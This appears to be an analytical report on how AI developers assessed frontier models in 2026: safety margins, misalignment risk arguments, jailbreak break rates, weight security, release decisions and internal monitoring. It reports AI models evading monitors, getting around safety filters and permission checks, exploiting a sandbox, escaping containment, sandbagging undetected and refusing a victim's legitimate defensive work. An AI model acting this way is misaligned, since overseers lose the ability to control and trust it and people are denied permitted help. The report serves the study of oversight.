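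Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version during training for this purpose. It also offers its most capable model in two forms with identical weights. Fable is for everyone and blocks dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, identifies which version the testers used in each case.

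Tests for deception or sabotage need the version of the model that people will use, not the one without safeguards, because safety training can change how a model behaves as well as what it refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result is a good reason to examine the filters closely, but it doesn't show how often a criminal using the finished product would succeed.

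### Working out a safety margin

The Code requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in ability, errors in the assessment (such as weak elicitation) and safeguards that fail. The developer must give the details in its Model Report.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 19 of 50, or 38%. Because 50 tasks are a small sample of all the tasks an attacker might care about, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 52%. The developer can't rule out that the true rate is above the threshold.

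The developer therefore writes more tasks, and the model solves 76 of 200. The score is still 38%, but the larger test removes much of the random error, so the upper bound falls to about 45%, which is 5 points below the threshold.

A larger test does not correct for weak elicitation, because testers who use poor prompts will underestimate the model however many tasks they include. Suppose that on earlier models, outside experts got scores 10 points higher than the developer's own staff did. Adding 10 points to the upper bound gives 55%, which puts the model over the threshold again. With this allowance, the model could solve no more than 66 of the 200 tasks (33%) and stay below the threshold. The developer has not yet allowed for improvements after release.

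The developer can now either hire those experts to test this model, which would replace the 10-point guess with a measurement, or treat the model as having reached the threshold and add the safeguards. The second option is often quicker, and Anthropic has used it for known chemical and biological weapons, where it "treats" recent models as having the dangerous capability. Choosing the allowance after seeing the score would be dishonest, because the developer could make almost any result pass that way.

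Real margins are often less explicit. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it decided that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it found that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. A list of weaknesses is useful evidence, particularly if a weapons programme could not easily work around them, but it doesn't show how much better the next model would have to be to cross the threshold.

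### The misalignment argument of August 2026

A percentage is even less useful for assessing misalignment, since no score can prove that a model has no hidden aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, therefore makes its case through a chain of claims. It covers the period up to July 15, when the most capable models were Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall, and Anthropic has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

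In this scenario, a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. A model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It might plant flaws in code to help a later model, or poison that model's training data. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It might also carry out sabotage at other AI developers, or interfere in the decisions of major governments.

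Anthropic then separates three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that affects the model's behaviour almost everywhere (pervasive), and an unknown kind that appears only in certain circumstances (context-dependent). For each, the risk depends on how likely the problem is to exist, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and how likely Anthropic is to stop it. Eight claims fill in those quantities:

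1. Models are *unlikely* to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose without detection.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is *low*. Anthropic has seen worrying behaviour, but attributes it to models trying to complete their tasks.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is *very unlikely*.
4. The expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is *low*, partly because current models would struggle to get every step of a catastrophic plan right.
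5. Anthropic is *likely* to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. A model would probably have to try several times, and monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt.
6. Anthropic is only *somewhat likely* to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight pathways cover the danger *sufficiently*.
8. The risk that someone deliberately trains a model to be misaligned is *low*.

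Four arguments support Claim 3. Earlier models with similar training did not turn out to have the problem. When researchers deliberately used training that encouraged bad behaviour, the results were easy to notice. The training of the new models was somewhat unlikely to have produced a problem that stayed hidden throughout. Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour found no sign of one.

Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from very low in February to low after disclosures that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. It also acknowledged four limitations: models may be better at hiding misconduct than it believes, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and context-dependent misalignment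 may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The first limitation is the most serious, because most of the argument depends on Claim 1. Anthropic treats the lack of evidence of severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if Anthropic would have found evidence of any that existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of severe misalignment before testing was 5%. If the tests would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model can hide it well enough that the tests would catch it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 3.6%, roughly seven times as high.

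The four arguments for Claim 3 are weaker together than they look. Anthropic says two of them make misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and combines them into "very unlikely". This would be sound if the arguments were independent, but the record of earlier models and the tests of the new ones both rely on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment. A model that could defeat Anthropic's oversight would therefore undermine both.

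The evidence on Claim 1 then got slightly worse. In the September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Its monitoring of internal use found rare cases of the model getting around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic thought the model was trying to finish users' tasks in all of them. Anthropic found no long-term deception or deliberate underperformance. These results are encouraging, but a model that is good at acting covertly could evade the monitoring that produced them.

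The evidence on known misalignment is better, though some of it is uncomfortable. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a later Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic warned that these figures don't predict real behaviour. The overall risk could still be low if such situations are rare and somebody usually intervenes, but given these figures, the second claim depends heavily on those two conditions.

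A "low" risk rating is defensible for last summer's models, mainly because they probably couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan. That argument will weaken as models become more capable, even if their behaviour doesn't change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured, on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Anthropic's report lets outsiders see which claim new evidence affects, so they can dispute specific claims rather than just a score.

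### Why good scores can mislead

**Saturated tests.** According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at low in August but was less confident in it, because its best task-based tests had saturated. It had to rely more on measures such as the pace of its own research. In a more troubling case from the September card, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 planned and ran simulated influence campaigns, and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people.

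Both criticisms of the test are fair. But a safety margin is meant to cover inconclusive results, and a score already in the threshold range leaves no margin. The cautious response is to treat the model as having reached the tier until a better test shows otherwise. If developers could discount a worrying score because the test was too easy, they should also discount reassuring scores from poor tests.

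**Models that recognise tests.** A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic looks for this by examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers, and scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the figures:

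| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 43% |

Cheema objects that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, in what direction or by how much. The objection is a good one, because readers can't work out from the percentages alone how far to discount the other results. Suppose that the model suspects a test in 43% of transcripts, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 3% of the rest. The overall rate would be 0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 3%, or about 2.1%, while the rate in real use, with no suspicion, would be 3%. A developer could publish the two rates separately, but they would still be an imperfect guide, since the scenarios that seem most like tests may differ in other ways too.

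Mistaking a real situation for a simulation is also dangerous, because a model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real may then cause harm. In the cybersecurity incidents behind the August rating, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but they could reach real systems.

**Rushed schedules.** Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and the card for Opus 5.5 on September 22. The gap of fifteen working days is shorter than the testing time the Code suggests for most risks. The two assessments may have overlapped, so the dates don't prove that anyone hurried, but they leave little time to learn from one release before the next. A clearer sign that models can be released before the evidence is reviewed comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had its own incident while testing Mythos 5. eWeek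 reports that Anthropic's review of the transcripts was still pending after Mythos 5.1 came out. By then, Anthropic had issued two assessments of misalignment risk without that review.

Published assessments can also contain errors. Three days after issuing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to explain that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. A reader of the first version could easily have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic was right to publish a dated correction.

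**Testing a different version.** A developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and testers who need weeks often have to start on an early one. Later training can add abilities or change behaviour. In September, Anthropic used the final snapshots "unless otherwise specified", but gave external evaluators "different iterations" of the model. An early snapshot is acceptable if the developer repeats some of the tests on the final version and gets similar results. If the scores differ by more than the test error, the earlier findings no longer apply to the final version.

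A periodic report can also be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's August report covered only the period up to July 15. The company released Opus 5 after that date but before publishing the report, so readers had to rely on the system card for information about the new model.

### What outside testers received

Developers run most of these tests themselves and have a financial stake in the results. Appendix 3.5 of the Code therefore requires independent external evaluators to take part. Developers are exempt only if they use the shortcut for similarly safe models or can't find a qualified evaluator, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Anthropic's releases in the second half of 2026 show how much these arrangements vary.

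| Model | Outside testing |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | METR tested its ability to automate AI research; UK AISI also tested the model |
| Opus 5 (July) | UK AISI tested it on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attacks |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 1) | METR tested its ability to automate AI research; UK AISI had no access before release |
| Opus 5.5 (September 22) | External testers examined its ability to automate AI research |
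| Mythos 5.2 (November) | METR reported on its capabilities |

METR's findings on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's own. Anthropic says that external evaluators may receive the model with its harmlessness training, without it, or in both forms, and that their results contribute to the decision to launch. Another outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Outside testing is useful even when the overall conclusion stays the same, because a different set-up can reveal behaviour that the developer's own tests did not.

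The most obvious gap is that AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1. It had tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review. In the incident during AISI's tests, a person rejected the model's code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. The pause may explain why AISI did not get the next model, but eWeek treats the reason as an open question. It was a bad time to lose an experienced government tester, because Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

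Evaluators need access to the developer's evidence as well as to the model. An evaluator who has only the finished chatbot and a week to use it can find faults, but can't say much about whether the developer's overall estimate of risk is right. When METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier analysis of automated research, it received five passages that were left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, so readers can see which ones they can't check for themselves.

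The Code's rules on publication apply to independent evaluators who study a model after release. The developer must give them the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning the models produce. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it may not delay their findings by more than 30 working days unless publication would materially increase the risk or the case is similarly exceptional. A contract for testing before release could use the same terms. If it lets the developer veto publication, readers may learn only about the tests that went well.

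## Testing the safeguards and deciding on release

Testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. If the model has reached a threshold, they put the safeguards back and try to get past them, because the developer now has to show that the finished product is safe enough to release.

### Building the case

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the clearest instructions. Staff list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards that would prevent it, decide how to measure whether those safeguards work, and set the result the safeguards must achieve. They write this up in a Safeguards Report, with the test results, the residual risk and any weaknesses in the evidence.

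OpenAI also suggests claims that such a report might make. The table pairs some of them with tests that could support or undermine them.

| How harm could happen | What the developer claims | How to test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with an attack | The model refuses, even when people try to trick it | Attack the model directly, with no filters around it |
| The model helps anyway | Monitors catch the user before much harm is done | Attack the whole product, and measure how many attacks the monitors catch and how quickly |
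| A vetted user misuses wider access | Only trustworthy people get that access | Check the vetting, and simulate a stolen account |
| The model does harm on its own initiative | The model keeps to its instructions | Give it tempting chances to break the rules in a simulation |
| The model breaks the rules and hides it | Human and AI oversight stops it in time | Tell the model to evade the monitors, and see whether it can |

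OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a public summary of one of these reports. The company considered three cyberattack disasters: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It also considered less obvious routes, such as a user splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking requests across several accounts. A filter that checks each message separately would miss this, so OpenAI widened its monitoring of high-risk users to include more context.

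Google DeepMind's framework includes a similar step under a different name. Before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, adopts them as a goal but acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in other industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

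Neither company's framework gives a numerical limit for the remaining risk. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it, which leaves a lot to judgement. A reviewer should therefore check what result staff required of each safeguard, and that they set this requirement before the tests.

### Attacking the safeguards

OpenAI tested Astra's own refusals without the finished product's filters. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of attacks, since OpenAI's fixed test sets use prompts designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed set from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

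The filters then have to catch the attacks that the model lets through. If a filter missed one attack in ten, and its mistakes were independent of the model's, only 0.85% of attacks would get past both (8.5% × 10%). In practice, a disguise that gets an attack past the model may well get it past the filter too. Multiplying the two rates therefore tends to make the safeguards look better than they are, so the developer has to attack the whole product to measure how often attacks succeed.

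Outsiders also measure this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI security, gives the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also runs public contests. In its contest from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate varied widely by model. It was 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

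Current safeguards therefore stop most casual attackers but not persistent ones. Even if each attempt has only a 1.4% chance of success, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 51%). OpenAI accounts for this in its tests with automated attackers that adapt over a long conversation. It gives them a set number of attempts, and Astra passes only if every attempt fails.

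A break rate also doesn't show how much harm a successful attack could do. One jailbreak might get a single vague answer about chemistry, while another might unlock everything the model knows. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, proposed a severity scale to distinguish them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how the scale grades a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use, much as security engineers grade software flaws. With such a scale, a company could decide before testing which grade of jailbreak would stop a release.

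### From break rates to residual risk

An example with partly invented numbers shows why breadth matters. Suppose someone needs ten dangerous answers to make a weapon. Each attempt has a 3% chance of producing one, which is close to Gray Swan's biological figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the person banned. The chance of getting one answer before a ban is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01), or about 76%, so the chance of getting all ten is about 6% (0.76^10).

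If the person instead finds a jailbreak that works on every question, one success is enough, and the chance rises from 6% to 76% at the same break rate. The 6% figure also depends on a banned person being unable to open a new account and continue with the answers already collected.

OpenAI reasons similarly about known biological and chemical weapons. It worries less about a single answer getting past its safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that help difficult to get.

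This reasoning is less reassuring about hacking. In a supervised test, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of a web browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. Experts gave it a goal and ordinary tools but no ideas, so a single jailbreak at the start could be enough for a whole operation. But the 41 hours of work would also give monitors plenty of time to notice the attack.

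Strong safeguards can cause harm by blocking defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but the models refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. An estimate of residual risk should include such cases, because attackers can also use the less guarded model.

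### Protecting the weights

Filters and bans work only while the developer runs the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters and train away its refusals, so good results against jailbreaks can't make up for poor security. A developer can add a filter the day before release, but needs to secure the weights as soon as they exist.

Under the EU's Code, each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security should protect against. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The goal must also reflect what the developer's models can do now and are expected to do later. The developer then chooses measures that meet the goal.

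The Code leaves the level of protection to the developer. RAND's five levels are the usual way to describe it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
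| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, $1 billion |

Each level above level 2 involves an attacker with at least ten times as much money as the attacker at the level below. This helps explain why Anthropic won't promise to reach level 4 on its own.

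A reviewer should check which insiders a Security Goal covers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. The Code requires the goal to cover insiders but doesn't specify how skilled they might be, so a company could satisfy it on paper by planning only for careless or unskilled employees. That would be a poor plan for a model that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

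The model can also threaten security from within. OpenAI gave Astra 22 hacking targets inspired by software in its internal systems, and Astra broke into 10 of them, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind that kind of software, but a defence that held against one generation of models can fail against the next.

### The choices at the decision

With the estimate of residual risk in hand, a developer has more options than releasing the model or not.

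| Choice | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | The safeguards have held up and the remaining risk is acceptable | Real attackers are more persistent than the testers |
| Release to vetted users | Defenders or researchers need abilities that are too dangerous for everyone | A vetted user misuses the access or loses control of an account |
| Release with reduced abilities | The developer can separate dangerous tasks from ordinary ones | The limits block legitimate work, or a jailbreak removes them |
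| Delay | Better safeguards are within reach | Commercial pressure ends the delay before they are ready |
| Withdraw | New evidence shows that the risk is higher than expected | People have already copied published weights |

Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code stops signatories from going ahead when a risk is unacceptable or when they can foresee that it soon will be. A developer that expects its filters to fail against next month's attacks should therefore act before they fail. Otherwise, the Code leaves the choice among these options to the developer, as most of the companies' own frameworks do.

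### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models in limited release until June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. That is longer than the time from Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview in April to the end of the limited release, so Amodei was presumably counting from an earlier internal date. Anthropic now reserves Mythos for vetted users and offers everyone else the more restricted Fable.

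Anthropic's policy required little of this. It called for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, but it had no threshold for cyberattacks, one of the areas in which Mythos was strongest. Anthropic used its own judgement in holding the model back, since the policy's text would have allowed general sale as soon as those protections were ready.

In this case Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required. But the policy included no test for when to end the delay, and outsiders would have had no way to object if it had lasted four weeks instead of four months. A cyber threshold would have fixed both problems, and Anthropic now has enough experience with these models to write one.

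### How OpenAI came to release Astra

After warning on August 7 that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack, OpenAI stepped up its test attacks on the model's safeguards and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also paused some training, which the next section covers. On September 1, it confirmed the rating and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

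OpenAI limited the abilities of the standard version and gave full access only to vetted organisations. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. Forlini reports that full access went to a small group that included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would not name the organisations. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, notes that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' work that is unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

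Besides safeguards during development and before release, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified what safeguards and security would meet a "Critical standard". The framework doesn't specify them.

On September 1, OpenAI described two dangers, misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model, and explained the protections it had built into Astra against each. But a standard should exist before anyone measures a model against it, and should apply to the next model as well. The more natural reading is therefore that OpenAI had not met the condition for continuing development, even if the protections were good. The company could still argue that its account was the missing specification.

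Judgement made OpenAI more cautious about Astra's rating. The outside testing firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the lack of a successful attack to justify a High rating, but it gave more weight to its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke into both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

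The case that the safeguards limit misuse is fairly strong, since the public version refuses the most dangerous work and OpenAI tested those refusals hard. The timing is awkward, however, because on September 1 OpenAI was still running a new wave of attacks on safeguards it had already publicly declared sufficient. According to the system card, OpenAI had run new rounds of automated attacks by the time of release, so the final decision may have taken them into account.

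The case that Astra is not misaligned has a bigger weakness, which is that Astra can evade some monitoring when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a test in which models were given very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But the overview also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and could sometimes get sabotage past the internal monitors.

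In this situation, where a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's main answer was that Astra is less inclined to misbehave than Sol was. That may well be true, but the monitors are there in case OpenAI is wrong about the model's tendencies. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The caveat is right, and it weakens the most reassuring test result in the case for release.

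### Whether OpenAI has rewritten its framework

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but as of August 18, 2026, it had only promised the update. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fit the systems it was building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version as of early December 2026. On September 28 it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, outlines its protections from research to release, but it describes current practice and doesn't replace the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which covers legal duties, doesn't replace it either. In that document, OpenAI says it will keep using and developing the Preparedness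 Framework alongside the new one.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both Critical for cyberattack, while its published framework still required it to halt development until it had specified a standard for Critical models. OpenAI may have a detailed internal standard, but without a public one, a reviewer can check whether it described its safeguards but not whether they match what it decided a Critical model needs.

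### Anthropic's delay of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down, but news reports disagreed about what it had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that a model's public release was delayed by six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay to training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

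Anthropic most likely made separate decisions that some reports treated as one. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that detect dangerous requests. That pause has no fixed length, so the six weeks fit the pretraining delay better. Amodei also mentions limits on the internal use of one model.

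Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the pause in releases. Amodei said the classifiers fell short of what Anthropic believes *more capable* models need, which is a higher standard than the ASL-3 protections it has firmly promised. The policy's clauses on delay apply only to models past the automated-research threshold, but Amodei gave misuse as the reason for the pause.

The EU's Code may have required the pause even if Anthropic's own policy did not. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to release a model in Europe only if it determines that the model's risks are acceptable, and a signatory that considers its misuse filters inadequate for the model would find that hard to do.

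Amodei also had a political purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation to slow frontier AI and presents Anthropic's actions as first voluntary steps towards it. This doesn't make the safety reason less genuine, and a company that accepts a costly delay is more persuasive than one that only asks for a law. But the political purpose gives Anthropic an interest in overstating how much it sacrificed by delaying.

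The most useful detail Anthropic could publish would be the result the classifiers must achieve before releases resume. Outsiders could then tell whether the pause ended because the safeguards improved or because the company had waited long enough. They could also compare the required result with the performance of the classifiers on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released earlier that month.

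## Assessing models before they are used inside the company

Amodei's announcement of November 30 affected Anthropic's staff as well as its customers, because the company also limited internal use of one model. Employees are the first to use any new model. They test it, do research with it and connect it to company systems, often weeks before the public can try it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not a public release follows.

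### Why a check at release comes too late

In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes training a model on March 1. On March 5, 300 engineers start using it to write code, including the software that will train its successor. The company completes its release assessment on April 25 and concludes that the model can't be trusted. The company can still cancel the release, but the model has already had seven weeks to plant flaws in its code.

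A check just before release is early enough to prevent misuse by the public, but thieves could take the weights long before that, and a misaligned model could do harm as soon as staff give it access. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for misalignment that is known or appears only in certain circumstances. One reason, according to its policy, is that a model used extensively by staff at a major AI company could influence how they train later models and distort the evidence they use to judge whether those models are safe. A release assessment that relied on such evidence might miss the problem.

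Testing a model without its safeguards is itself dangerous. During tests in 2026, models from several developers reached real outside systems. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) refers to recent incidents at every major AI lab. A developer therefore needs to assess the test environment before testing begins and assume that the model may be more capable than expected.

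A release date can get in the way of making tests safer. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's July incident. According to the article, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. If a company schedules its tests as the last step before a launch, anyone who wants to make the tests safer has to argue for delaying the launch.

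Some internal use is still necessary, because tests don't find everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The failures appeared while few people were using the model, which is a good argument for widening internal access in steps.

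### OpenAI's pauses in training

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided task by task what could resume, giving priority to safety research. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no date for starting that run.

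OpenAI had already been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement on August 7 to any use with tools. OpenAI describes the process as follows:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
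2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

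OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. eWeek puts it at a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. If the monitored work takes up 60 of every 100 units of computing, monitoring adds 12 units, or about 11% of the new total of 112. That is a lot of computing, but a frontier developer can manage it, and reviewers can cite the figure when another company says that close monitoring is impractical.

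An incident tested the new system on September 20, when an internal research model reached an outside service from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff needed a further two and a half hours to halt the run by hand. If the alert was of the highest priority, that was five times the August rule's limit.

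*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time until October 1. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with better alignment training. Starting over was a sensible precaution, since repairing the environment would not remove any bad habits the model had already learned.

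By November OpenAI had a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of the command, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. This was the right thing to fix, because the September incident showed that OpenAI could notice a problem quickly but could not reliably stop it. A reviewer should ask any developer how quickly it can notice a problem, how quickly it can stop one, and when staff last practised a shutdown.

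### Safety cases for training

On September 28, a week after that incident, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from smaller runs, from earlier snapshots and from the strength of the environment that contains the model. It also has to revise the argument as the model changes. OpenAI's guidelines, as summarised by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, cover three kinds of protection:

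- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Attack teams keep testing the environment, and staff store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

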